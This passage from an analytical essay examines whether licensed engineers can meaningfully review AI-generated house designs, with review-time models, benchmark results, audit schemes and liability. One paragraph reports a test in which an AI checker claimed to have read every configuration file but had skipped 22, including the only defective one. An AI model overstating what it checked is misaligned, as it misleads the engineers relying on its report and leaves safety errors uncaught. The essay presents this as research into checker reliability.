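The requirement to know the abilities of the people doing the work is harder to apply to AI. Florida's phrase "technical personnel" does not naturally describe software. If the requirement doesn't cover software, an engineer would need to know less about a new AI system than about a drafter she has worked with for years. Applying it by analogy makes more sense, but the developer may replace the model several times a year, and a new version can be worse at designing footings even if it is better at framing.

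She could test each version on houses whose correct designs she already knows. If the true rate of dangerous mistakes is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

If she tests 40 houses and finds no dangerous mistakes, she can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 7 percent. To show that it is below 1 percent, she would need about 300 houses without a dangerous mistake. At 15 minutes each, that would take 75 hours for every new version. The test houses would also have to resemble the ones she designs for clients.

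No board demands statistics like these about a human drafter, whom an engineer might come to trust after a few dozen jobs. But a drafter's abilities rarely change overnight, as an AI system's can when its developer releases a new version. Engineers could reduce the work of testing by sharing tests or by staying with one version for as long as the developer offers it.

Licensing the developers' staff might also help. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. An engineer might then rely on a licensed person's assessment of the model, much as she relies on another engineer's soil report. At present she relies mostly on the developer's claims and her own tests.

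The engineer who sealed the first output would fail most parts of responsible charge. Another engineer could use the same system and meet the standard if she set the criteria, chose among alternatives, tested the version she used and reviewed the results. So it seems better to classify each use of an AI system than the system itself. When the engineer has made the decisions and the system only calculates, it is a tool. When it proposes decisions for her to accept or reject, the rules for subordinates fit better. If she first learns of those decisions from finished drawings that she does not intend to change, her position is much like that of someone reviewing a stranger's plans.

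### Whether engineers must be able to reproduce the output

North Carolina's reproduction standard could be read to require very different amounts of work. The word "capable" describes the engineer, so someone who can design a house without AI may meet the standard without spending time on any particular design. Elsewhere, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors asks that licensees be able to understand and replicate results and, "if necessary", reproduce them, which also suggests that they need not repeat every calculation.

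A stricter board might want her to prove her ability by reproducing each design. In the earlier example, redoing the engineering for the house took 14 hours. If drafting takes another 10, the whole job takes 24 hours without AI and 4 hours with it. If she also had to redo all the engineering, the AI-assisted job would take 18 hours, and the saving would fall from 20 hours to 6, which would come from the drafting.

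The strict version need not be quite so slow, because she could still use conventional software. She could enter the loads into a beam program and compare the answers. She could also redo only the parts most likely to hurt someone. In the earlier example, the garage beam, wall bracing and footings took 6 of the 14 hours. If she redid only those, the job would take 10 hours and she would still save 14 hours. The words "if necessary" could support this compromise.

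It is also unclear what she must reproduce. Suppose the system compares 10,000 bracing layouts and selects one that uses 8 percent less timber. She could not repeat that search in a reasonable time, but she could calculate whether the chosen layout resists the wind, which is what the occupants' safety depends on. A board that required her to repeat the search would rule out some economical designs without making anyone safer.

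On a sensible reading, the standard keeps engineers from using AI to work in fields they don't understand, as the buyer did with the CD-ROM. It also requires a way to check the work without AI, which is useful because a second AI system might make the same mistake as the first. An engineer who can redo the design can still answer questions about it ten years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model.

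A board could test this ability more easily than it can prove that supervision was missing. An investigator could give the engineer a span and a load and ask her to choose a beam. Some engineers who pass that test today may fail it after ten years of leaving such work to AI. Cornett expects boards to face a generation that learned with AI by default, some of whom may never have designed a house without it. Occasionally reproducing a design in full would help engineers keep the skill.

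An engineer's ability to reproduce a design does not show that she looked at it. An engineer who could design any one of 3,000 houses could seal all 3,000 designs without reading them and still meet this part of North Carolina's guidelines. She would break the guidelines' other requirements, which include reviewing the work in progress and the final product and take time on every house.

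## How many AI-generated designs one engineer can check

An engineer's working hours limit how many AI-generated designs she can seal, but she can seal more by spending less time on each. The added risk depends on how often the designs are wrong and how many of the mistakes she finds.

### A model of review time

Let *H* be the hours she spends reviewing designs in a year and *t* the hours she spends on each. The number of designs she seals is

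*N* = *H* ÷ *t*

Let *e* be the error rate, meaning the share of designs that reach her with a serious error, one that could injure someone. Let *m* be the miss rate, meaning the share of those errors that her review fails to find. If she corrects every error she finds, the number of designs she seals with a serious error is

*N* × *e* × *m*

Suppose the engineer spends 1,800 hours a year reviewing designs. At six hours each, which was enough in the earlier example to recalculate the garage beam, wall bracing and footings, she seals 300 a year. At 20 minutes each, she seals 5,400. The error and miss rates below are invented.

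| Error rate | Time per design | Miss rate | Designs sealed | Serious errors sealed | Share of sealed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 hours | 20% | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 10% | 20 minutes | 70% | 5,400 | 378 | 7% |
| 1% | 20 minutes | 70% | 5,400 | 38 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 6 hours | 20% | 300 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

If the error rate stays at 10 percent, cutting the review from six hours to 20 minutes makes each building much less safe. But if AI lowers the error rate to 1 percent, a building whose plans got a 20-minute review is safer than one whose plans started at 10 percent and got six hours. The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.9 percent. A 20-minute review misses 70 percent of those errors, which leaves about 2 percent, the same as a six-hour review leaves when the rate starts at 10 percent.

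The seal contributes little to that safety. Slow review of the worse designs lowers the share with a serious error from 10 percent to 2 percent, while quick review of the better ones lowers it only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. A buyer of the better designs would be nearly as safe without the seal.

Slow review of the better designs would be safest but expensive. For 5,400 designs, it would take 18 engineers instead of one and let 11 errors through instead of 38. The extra 30,600 hours would prevent 27 errors, at about 1,130 hours or $170,000 each, assuming $150 an hour. With the worse designs, the same hours would prevent 270 errors at $17,000 each. Careful review therefore costs more per error prevented as AI improves, though $170,000 may still be worth spending to prevent a collapse.

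The model uses a fixed miss rate, which is probably too optimistic. An engineer who quickly reviews the better designs finds a serious error about once every 111 hours. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, so her miss rate might rise as the designs improve.

### How many errors reviewers find

Much of the evidence on miss rates is old or comes from simulations. *Error Control in Member Design* found that checks did most to improve reliability when they caught between 60 and 90 percent of errors (a miss rate of 10 to 40 percent). This was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether engineers can check that well. Stewart and Melchers modelled how detection depends on the size of the error, the time spent and the checker's experience. The planted-error survey in *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV* covered only wind calculations, so we can't infer from it how many errors an engineer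 would find in 20 minutes with a full set of house plans.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Stewart (1992), in *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design*, simulated a designer working through the 11 steps of sizing a concrete beam. The error rates came from surveys and earlier research, and ranged from about 1.3 percent for looking up a value in a table to 7.7 percent for a six-step calculation. Whenever a result looked unreasonable, the simulated designer went back over the earlier steps. This rechecking cut the average number of errors per beam from 0.285 to 0.076. It removed 93 percent of the errors in six-step calculations but only 30 percent of table lookup errors.

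Someone who reads the wrong row of a table often gets a believable number, so nothing prompts a second look. An AI system that assumes the wrong soil strength could cause the same problem, because the footing would be the right size for the assumed soil and the drawing would look normal.

In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) simulated the design of a beam in an office building. Without any check, 78 percent of designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85 percent, and a further check by a superior to 89 percent. The superior therefore missed about 73 percent of the flawed designs that remained after self-checking.

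However, the superior caught most of the dangerous errors. With an experienced designer, the superior's check cut the chance that a single beam would fail from 5.2 in 1,000 to 1.0 in 1,000. The simulated superior only judged whether the result seemed realistic, so this is some evidence for a quick look, but it is weak because the researchers considered their error rates subjective and thought the results useful only for comparing design processes. A quick look helps only if the dangerous errors look wrong to the reviewer.

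Engineers may be losing some of their ability to notice such errors. Jones argues in *Error Checking and the Black Box*, an article for structural engineers, that those who leave calculations to software can lose both their knowledge of the method and their intuition for when an answer is wrong. This is one engineer's opinion, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on reviews of AI-generated plans. Hanson (2021) interviewed 35 structural engineers for *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results*, but interviews can't measure what share of errors engineers miss, because engineers can't report errors they never noticed.

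An engineer cannot count on the safety margins in building codes to make up for errors she misses. Design standards do not account for human error, according to Structure magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014).

An engineer could measure her miss rate by asking a colleague to plant errors. Suppose the colleague hides one serious error in each of 50 designs and mixes those designs in with her ordinary work. If she misses 35 of the errors, her miss rate is about 70 percent, give or take 13 percentage points. Checking the 50 designs would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each. The test might also help her stay alert by giving her more errors to find. She and the colleague would have to keep careful records so that no planted error reached a builder.

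### How often AI systems get designs wrong

In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems design building structures under codes from China, Europe, the United States, Japan, India and New Zealand. The systems could try a limited number of designs in a physics program, which calculated whether each met the code's limits under gravity, wind and earthquake loads.

When the systems only had to choose the sizes of structural members, about 94 to 98 percent of their answers met these limits. This part of the test was the most like designing an ordinary house. The failure rate was roughly 2 to 6 percent, a range that includes the 2.9 percent break-even point. But an engineer can't simply use it as her error rate, because a code violation isn't always dangerous, and the test supplied the site's loading requirements, which a real system might get wrong.

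The systems did much worse when they also had to change the structure's layout, for example by adding a wall. The researchers' own system met the limits in 77 to 91 percent of its answers, depending on which language model it used. Only 24 to 36 percent also passed further earthquake and wind simulations and a rule on the proportions of beams. A simple automatic correction for the beam rule raised the best result from 36 to 45 percent. The language models were versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Stronger models were available and might narrow the gap.

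AI systems are also better at reading drawings than at revising them. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real drawings of bridges and tunnels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95 percent of questions about the drawings correctly. But in 19 design tasks that required revising a sheet to suit new dimensions, such as a wider slab, it wrote only 48 percent of the changed values correctly.

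In one of these tasks, the model had to redraw the steel reinforcement in part of a bridge support. It made one bar 7,902 millimetres long instead of 8,712 and failed to update another bar, so all the totals were wrong. Because each total depends on earlier numbers, a reviewer who recalculates one may find a mistake made several steps before it.

The test compared each drawing with the original designer's file and did not check whether the structure was strong enough, so 52 percent is not a rate of dangerous errors. The older GPT-5.6 Sol got 72 percent of the single-sheet questions and 40 percent of the changed values right. The newer model did 21 percentage points better at reading drawings but only eight points better at design. An engineer who judges an AI system by how well it answers questions about a drawing could easily overestimate its ability to produce one.

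None of these tests gives the rate of serious errors in AI-designed houses. An engineer who wants to justify a 20-minute review would have to estimate that rate herself, with the kind of testing described in the previous section.

### What a second AI system can catch

If an engineer has only 20 minutes, she could have another AI system check the design first. The start-up Structured AI already does something similar, checking whole drawing sets before a senior engineer reviews them, according to Engineering News-Record's *Construction Quality Startup Structured AI Raises $4.2M Seed Round*. The engineering firm Syska Hennessy has tested the product and likes it, but is also an investor in the company.

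Independent results are less favorable, though they come from older models. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks based on real construction documents, many with planted errors such as wrong labels or references to nonexistent details. Average scores ranged from about 38 to 88 out of 100, depending on the type of task and the setup. The agents often failed because they never found the right sheet. Better search tools raised scores by 32 points on questions about construction details but slightly lowered them on label checks. Most of the tasks tested coordination between documents, so the scores are poor evidence of whether an agent would notice a weak beam.

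An AI checker may also overstate how much it has checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test in which Claude Fable 5 reviewed about 100 computer configuration files. It reported reading them all but had not opened 22, including the one with the only planted defect. A checker could do the same with a drawing set, so an engineer should look at a log of the sheets it opened before relying on its report.

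Conventional programs can be more predictable. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026) describes floorcheck, a program that tests generated floor plans against fixed rules, including building-code minimums. It fully implements three of its six planned checks and part of a fourth. It lists anything it has not checked instead of marking it as passed, so the engineer knows what to check herself.

Even a thorough AI checker will miss errors that it shares with the designer. Let *s* be the share of serious errors that both systems would make, and *q* the share of the remaining errors that the checker misses. The checker's miss rate is then

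*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

Suppose 100 designs each contain one serious error. In 40 of them, both systems make the same wrong assumption about the site. The checker misses all of those and 10 percent of the other 60, so 46 errors remain. Running the checker again, or replacing it with one that catches all of the other 60, would still leave at least 40 errors.

The engineer catches more errors in her 20 minutes if she looks for those the checker can't detect. If she gives each design a general review and finds 30 percent of the remaining 46 errors, 32 get through. If she checks only the site assumptions and finds half of the 40 shared errors, 26 get through. She could check these assumptions by comparing the soil strength, snow load and roof layout with information from outside the AI system, such as a soil report.

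Two systems can share an error because they learned the same mistake or because both lack the same information. Jiang and colleagues give an example of the second. In 60 cases, including nearly all of those their system had failed, they had a language model decide whether to accept each design without the physics program's results. The model accepted 49 percent of the designs, but only 21 percent met the code's limits, so 58 percent of the accepted designs were noncompliant. With a stronger model from outside the design process, the figure was 57 percent. When the physics program made the decision, every accepted design met the limits it tested.

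Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* that designs can comply with code without a more capable language model, because a separate structural program and code checker can test each design and send back the failures. This is good advice for calculation errors, but it doesn't help if the inputs are wrong, as with the truss technician's snow load in the earlier example.

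### Firms that sell sealed AI plans

Spacial, a start-up, sells engineering plans for American homes. Its AI software turns an architect's drawings into structural, mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. Spacial says that AI agents validate each set and that its own licensed engineers review and stamp every plan. It says this process takes a project from plan to permit in days instead of months. CTech's *Spacial raises $10 million Seed round to automate U.S. home construction* reports that investors have put $10 million into the company.

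Spacial claims more than 140 active projects, but this doesn't show how many each engineer seals. If each project stayed active for a month, 140 at a time would come to 1,680 a year. Five engineers splitting the work would have about 5.4 hours for each project, while one working alone would have 64 minutes. To judge whether the reviews are careful, a client would need to know how many engineers seal the plans and how long they spend on each set.

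Employing the engineers could make lawful supervision easier, because they can choose the loads and materials before the software starts. Spacial's description covers only review and stamping, so a licensing board would probably ask what the engineers do before the review.

Other firms are automating design work that takes much longer. Fortune (2025) reports that Endra, a Swedish start-up, uses AI to design the heating, electrical and plumbing systems of commercial buildings, a job that can take a skilled engineer weeks. If a tool reduced 100 hours of design to one hour, a ten-hour review would go from a small part of the job to most of it. Clients would then have a strong incentive to ask for a shorter review.

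Adoption of AI products has been uneven. The design firm EVstudio wrote in *How AI Is Transforming Structural Design* that it was evaluating Genia, Lava and InspectMind but was not using them on current projects.

### Whether there are enough engineers

NCEES's *Squared* (2026) counts 1,021,124 engineering licences in the United States in 2025, about 3.5 percent more than a year earlier. Many engineers are licensed in several states, so the 537,991 licences recorded as resident better indicate the number of engineers. That figure is still somewhat high because 12 states and territories do not separate residents from non-residents.

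Most of these engineers do not design structures. In the year to September 2025, about 14 percent of candidates for the main professional exam took the structural engineering version. If the same share of existing licensees are structural engineers, the country has about 75,000 of them. This is a rough estimate, since the mix of candidates may have changed and other civil engineers also design houses.

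Suppose one million house designs a year needed a seal. At six hours per review, the work would take six million hours and occupy about 3,300 full-time engineers, or 4 percent of the estimated 75,000. At 20 minutes per review, it would occupy only 185. A national shortage of engineers is therefore an unlikely reason for 20-minute reviews of ordinary houses. Price is a more likely one, since at $150 an hour a six-hour review costs $900 and a 20-minute review costs $50.

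There could still be too few reviewers in places. Most structural engineers already have full-time work, and a hospital takes far longer to review than a house. As in Japan, there may also be few people qualified to check advanced structural designs. If AI made custom buildings so cheap that ten million designs a year needed seals, six-hour reviews would occupy about 33,000 engineers, or 44 percent of the estimated structural workforce.

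Architect magazine's *Only 3 Percent of Architects Are Under 30* reports that the United States gained more than 7,000 licensed architects in 2025, but warns that too few young people are entering the profession to replace those who will retire.

Using only 185 engineers for a million houses would also concentrate the risk. If one of them misunderstood a rule about wind bracing, she could repeat the mistake on 5,400 houses in a year. If she spent six hours on each house, she could repeat it on only about 300, and she would have more time to discover it.

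## Whether the history of plan stamping carries over to AI

If price decides how long an engineer spends on an AI-generated house, the history of plan stamping suggests that many reviews will be very short. The argument runs as follows:

1. When design becomes cheap and a seal stays mandatory, buyers look for the cheapest seal.
2. People outside the engineer's office cannot see how much review a seal represents.
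3. Licensing boards mostly act on complaints, so they don't catch more offenders just because engineers seal more designs.
4. Penalties are small compared with the income from sealing in large numbers.

Therefore, engineers' review of AI-generated designs will become nominal, starting with repetitive work at low fees.

In the previous section's example, six hours of review cost $900 and 20 minutes cost $50. Either seal gets the buyer a permit. A buyer who can't tell the reviews apart will probably choose the $50 one, and the careful engineer must shorten her reviews or find other work. The quick engineer has little reason to slow down if the board never hears of her, or if it fines her less than she earns in a month.

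None of the premises is true of every project. The argument only requires them to hold for a large share of the work, so exceptions alone are not a good objection.

### Insurers and clients who want a real review

Some buyers would lose a lot of money if a design were wrong, so they have a reason to pay for more than a stamp. Insurers also have a reason to want more than a stamp, because professional liability insurance pays when a designer's mistake harms a client or someone else. An insurer might refuse to cover a firm that seals AI-generated plans without reading them.

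NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) reports on a survey of the companies that insure American architects and engineers. Most insurers did not yet consider AI when deciding which firms to insure and at what price. But they were beginning to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work, and they advised firms to write policies on its use, approval and documentation. Insufficient oversight had already become a common cause of claims large enough to exhaust an insurance policy, though the insurers linked this to staff turnover and inexperienced designers, not to AI.

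The same survey gives a reason to doubt that insurers will demand much. The insurers described the market as competitive and favourable to buyers, so one that required six-hour reviews could lose customers to another that only asked a question on a form, which the insured firm answers itself.

Other insurers are moving to exclude AI. Hamilton introduced broad AI exclusions in its professional liability policies as early as 2024, and Berkley has drafted one covering incidents "attributable to" the use of AI, according to Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. A press release, WBOC's *AI-Assisted Design Work and E&O*, says that most policies in force in 2026 still treat AI-assisted design as ordinary professional work, but that insurers are filing new exclusions with state regulators. Fenwick's *End silent AI emerging AI exclusions coverage fragmentation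 and practical implications* warns that insurers may narrow coverage through revised definitions instead of one conspicuous clause.

Excluding AI from insurance policies is a poor way to get engineers to review more carefully. An engineer whose policy excludes AI can stop using it, pay any claims herself, or keep quiet about using it. Her insurer no longer has a reason to ask how she reviews AI output, because it won't pay for the mistakes. If the garage beam fails, the homeowner may have no insurance to claim against.

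Charging careless firms more would work better. Insurers' prices may come to reflect how well each firm governs its use of AI, according to a report described by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan of the law firm Slaughter and May. An engineer who could prove that she reviewed each design properly would then recover part of the cost of reviewing through a lower premium.

Large clients can also insist on proof. NSPE reports that owners often require $5 million to $10 million of coverage, and an owner who checks an engineer's insurance could ask who will review the design and for how long. Chantell Cornett, the Arizona board member, predicted in NCEES's newsletter that licensees who use AI with "documented oversight" will have an advantage over those who don't. This is plausible for hospitals and bridges, but someone who needs a seal for one garage beam may only want the permit and may never hire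 an engineer again.

The argument applies less easily to a builder that repeats one house on 500 lots. The work is repetitive and the fee per house is low, but one design error could mean 500 repairs, so the builder has good reason to pay for a careful review of the first house. Nominal review therefore seems most likely where the buyer is paying for a single cheap design and expects someone else, such as a later owner, to bear the cost of a mistake.

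### Software logs and digital seals

Today, outsiders cannot see how an engineer reviewed a design, and a digital seal does not record it. Design software could make the review visible by logging which sheets she opened, how long she kept them open and what she changed. This could be easier when AI drafts the design than when a person does.

Suppose an AI system finishes a 24-sheet set of house plans at 2:00 p.m. and the engineer seals it at 2:20. The log shows that she opened eight sheets. Unless she read the other 16 in another program or on paper, she did not review them, and the board wouldn't need her confession to establish that.

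A log is less useful for proving that a review was good. If every sheet was open for 15 minutes, the engineer might have studied them all or been away from her desk. If she expected an inspection, she could leave files open while she did other work. A log that covered all her projects and counted only one open sheet at a time would be harder to game, because the recorded time couldn't exceed the hours in the day. If she sealed 25 sets in an eight-hour day, she spent at most about 19 minutes on each, on average.

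Records of what she did would be better still. An independent beam calculation, a question to the owner about the soil, and a footing she enlarged all take some engineering thought, although an AI system could also produce convincing versions of them.

The buyer and the plans reviewer normally see none of this. Even the records that North Carolina's guidelines call for stay in the engineer's files until someone requests them. Unless cities or clients start requiring a log with the sealed plans, they will know as little about her review as they did about the flat-fee engineer's.

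### Audits that don't wait for a complaint

Engineers and Geoscientists BC, British Columbia's regulator, began randomly auditing individual engineers and geoscientists in July 2023, without waiting for complaints. Its *Individual Audit Program* sets a target of auditing 1 percent of them a year. The auditor examines documents and interviews the engineer about continuing education, quality management, ethics and declared areas of practice. Serious failures go to a committee, which can order a more technical review or refer the engineer for investigation.

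At 1 percent a year, an engineer has about a 26 percent chance of at least one audit in a 30-year career. This is much lower than the chance under New York City's self-certification programme. The individual audits also exempt sole practitioners, which would include many engineers who sell seals by themselves. The regulator may still reach some of them through its separate audits of firms.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC draws 40 percent of the firms it audits from the fields that appear most often in investigations and requests for practice advice, including structural engineering, according to its *Firm Audit Program*. It chooses the rest at random. It does not intend these audits to assess technical practice, and Alberta's regulator places the same limit on its own reviews (APEGA, 2025).

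Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Individual Audit Program Has Positive Results* (2024) reports that the first year of individual audits mostly found outdated descriptions of engineers' practice areas and weak continuing education plans. The engineers rated the experience 4 out of 5 for usefulness. The regulator did not mention plan stamping, but the audits were not designed to find it, so we can infer little about how common it is.

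Texas has a stronger version for engineers who certify that coastal buildings can withstand windstorms. Under *28 Tex. Admin. Code § 5.4640*, the state's insurance department can audit these engineers without a complaint, either by reviewing their documents or by visiting the building site. For buildings under construction, the engineer must verify that the work meets the wind requirements, so the department doesn't have to prove that she skipped something. If she doesn't supply the information, the department can refuse the certificate that the owner needs for insurance. That would upset her client immediately, whereas a fine from the engineering board might arrive years later. When an engineer certifies a finished building, the department can also file a complaint with the board about her work.

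The department normally gives an engineer at least 15 days' notice when it asks her to bring information to an audit. With AI, that is more than enough time to prepare an impressive file for a design she never reviewed. An auditor would learn more by asking for the original software log and interviewing her about the building on the day of the audit.

City plan reviewers are another safeguard, since they can catch a dangerous design without knowing how the engineer reviewed it, but they also miss many problems. In fiscal year 2001, designers self-certified 20,214 of the 57,172 permit applications New York City received. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* found that the city's audits had identified errors in 59 percent of the self-certified applications they covered. The comptroller's staff checked 73 applications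 and found errors in 67 percent. The city had already audited 25 of the 73, and in 14 of those it had missed problems that the comptroller found.

The figures are 25 years old, and many of the errors may have been harmless. They still show that a second check can be useful but miss errors. A city that received many more AI-generated plans would also have to hire more reviewers or spend less time on each set. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to think nominal review by engineers would be less dangerous than to doubt that their review will become nominal. An engineer might even check less if she expects the city to catch her mistakes.

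### Counting seals and renting engineers

Permit portals could help boards most by showing how many designs each engineer seals. No American building department appears to publish this count, but New York City does something similar for construction superintendents, who oversee building sites.

In April 2018, New York City stopped issuing permits if the named superintendent already had ten active jobs (NYC Department of Buildings, *Construction Superintendents*, 2018). It reduced the limit to five in June 2022. Before that change, the city had counted 360 superintendents with more than five jobs, although the average was three (The Real Deal, *New rules could squeeze supply of construction superintendents*, 2022). The limit later fell to three and then, in January 2026, to one (NYC Department of Buildings, *New Construction Superintendent Limitations Begin January 1, 2026*, 2025). Since July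 13, 2026, the city's permit portal has blocked a new permit if the superintendent is already on an active one (NYC Department of Buildings, *Follow-up 1 for Local Law 149 of 2021*, 2026).

The city can therefore count jobs per licence holder and act on the number automatically. In August 2022 it had 3,908 active superintendents for 2,632 sites that needed one, which was enough for one each if all of them were available, though The Real Deal reported fears of a shortage.

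Counting design seals would take more care. An engineer who sells house plans in 200 towns might file only ten sets a year in each, so no single town would notice anything odd. The state would have to combine the towns' records and distinguish small projects, such as patio covers, from large ones, such as hospitals, perhaps by recording each building's type and floor area.

Jordan shows what can happen when regulators turn such a count into a cap. The Jordanian Engineers Association limits the floor area that each engineer may work on in a year, based on qualifications and experience, and a firm's total allowance grows with the number of engineers on its books. The association also forbids an office to sign work that another office designed. *An Engineer's Latest Rip Off* (Abu Fouda, 2016) found that firms were renting engineers' unused allowances.

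One recent graduate, whom Abu Fouda calls Dirar, rented his annual quota of 4,500 square metres to a firm for 200 dinars a month. He signed a sham employment contract for 400 dinars a month, the minimum wage for an engineer. The firm registered him as the resident engineer on a building site he never saw. Abu Fouda posed as a new graduate, visiting four firms in Amman and telephoning seven others. Ten of the 11 agreed to a similar deal. Abu Fouda also visited ten building sites during working hours and found the named resident engineer missing from half of them.

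The association's former chairman said its previous council had dealt with more than 1,000 falsely registered engineers, out of about 8,000 working in engineering firms. But his successor, who had served on the same council, put the number at nearly 250.

The association tried a check like China's, removing engineers from a firm's quota if social insurance records showed that they worked elsewhere. This could not catch someone like Dirar, who had no other job. In another case, an office run by a senior association official had registered an electrical engineer for about two and a half years, but border records showed that he had spent all but 13 days of that time abroad.

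Jordan's quotas also spread work among engineers, and firms used only 58.8 percent of the total, which left plenty of quota to rent. American engineers who are retired or between jobs could have similar spare capacity under a cap on seals. If a state allowed each engineer 300 houses a year, a company with 5,400 AI-generated house designs a year would need 18 engineers, but it might employ one and rent 17 names. Dubai Municipality's *Foreign Engineering Branch Office* (2021) also ties volume to staff, with a standard of 9,000 square metres of current projects for each engineer. The regulator there would similarly have to check that the listed engineers do the work.

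A published count without a cap gives companies less reason to rent names. Some would still do it to avoid attention, but each extra name costs money and adds another person who might talk to an investigator. The register could list only names and totals, leaving out registration numbers so that it doesn't help forgers. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers advises engineers to share those numbers online only when necessary.

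### When many claims arrive at once

Civil liability is the strongest reason to doubt that penalties are too small, because, unlike the loss of a licence, it costs an engineer more as she seals more designs. AI could increase that liability, since one flaw in an AI system can affect every house designed with it, while a human drafter's mistakes may differ from house to house. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe a report predicting that insurers will prepare for a flaw in one widely used platform that triggers many claims at once.

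Suppose an engineer seals the designs for 5,400 houses in a year, and the system has sized the wall bracing incorrectly in 2 percent of them. If each of those 108 houses needs $50,000 of repairs, the total is $5.4 million. A $5 million insurance policy would not cover all of that, and if her policy excludes AI, it might pay nothing.

But she can lose only what she owns. An engineer with $300,000 in savings would lose everything over a $1 million claim, so adding another $4.4 million would not deter her more. The owners pay for the rest. Lawsuits are also slow. Some insurers in NSPE's survey said that disputes that once took about 18 months now take three to five years, and an engineer could seal many more designs in that time. Large claims should worry established firms that have money and reputations to lose much more than someone who sells seals for a few years before retiring.

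The premise about buyers has the most exceptions of the four, because big clients and some insurers can demand better reviews. The other three describe current practice reasonably well, but states could change that practice by requiring logs, auditing engineers and counting seals. The forecast is fairly convincing for cheap single houses but weak for hospitals.

### If the AI system is a better designer than the drafter

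A drafter who sells house plans usually knows less engineering than the engineer who stamps them, so a proper review has a good chance of improving the plans. An AI system may be better than the engineer at calculating beams and bracing. If so, she might find few errors in its calculations, and she could even replace a correct beam with a wrong one.

This gives her another reason to hurry, since her checks find fewer mistakes. But nominal review would do less harm because, as in the earlier model of review time, most of the safety would come from the better designs. The history of plan stamping could therefore be a good guide to how engineers will behave and still lead us to overestimate how many people will get hurt.

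She might still protect the owner by finding facts that the AI system doesn't have. If the previous owner filled in a pond where the garage will stand, a perfect calculation that assumes ordinary soil will give the wrong footing. She could prevent that by visiting the lot. If she only glances at the drawings, the owner mainly learns from her seal whom to blame if something goes wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this kind of role after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

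One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room's instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. The autopilot handed over control and the pilots failed to recover, so under those standards only the pilots could have malfunctioned.

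An engineer who must verify everything an AI system produces could end up in a similar position. If the system assumes the wrong soil conditions and she misses the error, the supplier can say it told users to verify the results, and the board can hold her responsible because she sealed the design.

The engineer usually has much more control than the pilots did, though. They had to react during an emergency, while she can ask for a soil report, take another six hours or refuse to seal. A self-employed engineer who chooses to seal 5,400 houses a year at 20 minutes each deserves the blame for what she misses. The description better fits an employee whose company gives her 25 sets a day and software whose assumptions she can't see. In that case, a fair investigation would also examine whoever set the quota. After the Hyatt Regency collapse, Missouri's board disciplined the engineering firm as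 well as the two engineers.

### Whether a seal that only assigns blame is worth having

Holding a person to blame can be useful. When a beam fails, the owner needs someone to pay for the repair and explain what happened, and software can do neither in court. People may also check a design more carefully if they know they will have to answer for it. Elish, too, considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines cannot answer to society in the same way, but she objects to blaming the nearest operator for decisions that other people controlled.

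A nominal seal is bad at both of these jobs. An engineer who never learned why the system chose a beam cannot explain the choice. She may also be unable to pay claims. Suppose 0.7 percent of the designs she seals have a serious error, and one in ten of those errors leads to a $400,000 claim. Her expected cost is $280 per design. If she charges $50, she is in effect selling insurance for less than a fifth of its expected cost.

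If the seal's only purpose were to ensure compensation for defects, a city could instead require the builder to buy a warranty or an insurance policy for each house. The insurer would have more money than one engineer and could refuse to cover bad designs. Requiring a seal is justified only if a qualified person made the important decisions or at least checked them, because otherwise the seal is just an expensive way to determine whom to sue.

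### Comparing the remedies

Each of the four main remedies attacks a different part of the argument.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory evaluation records | Outsiders could see what the engineer claims to have checked | AI can write a convincing record |
| Random board audits | Boards could find offenders without a complaint | Low audit rates miss a few very busy offenders |
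| Published seal counts | Clients and boards could see who seals too many designs | Companies can spread seals among rented names |
| Liability for the AI supplier | A firm that earns money from every design would also pay for errors | It does not cover wrong facts that the engineer supplied |

Compulsory records look weaker than they did before AI. New York's written evaluation was useful partly because writing one took effort. An AI system can now write a neat evaluation for every set of plans in a few minutes. A state that adopts the New York rule should ask for records that are harder to invent, such as the software log, or require the engineer to answer questions about the evaluation in person.

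Random audits don't rely on unhappy customers, but they are inefficient if a few engineers do most of the stamping. Suppose a state has 20,000 engineers, ten of whom seal thousands of designs without reading them. Auditing 1 percent at random each year would take 200 audits and find one of the ten about once a decade. If the state had seal counts and audited the 200 busiest engineers in comparable work, it could reach all ten in the first year, as long as they used their own names. It would still need some random audits to find people who rent names or stamp only a few designs.

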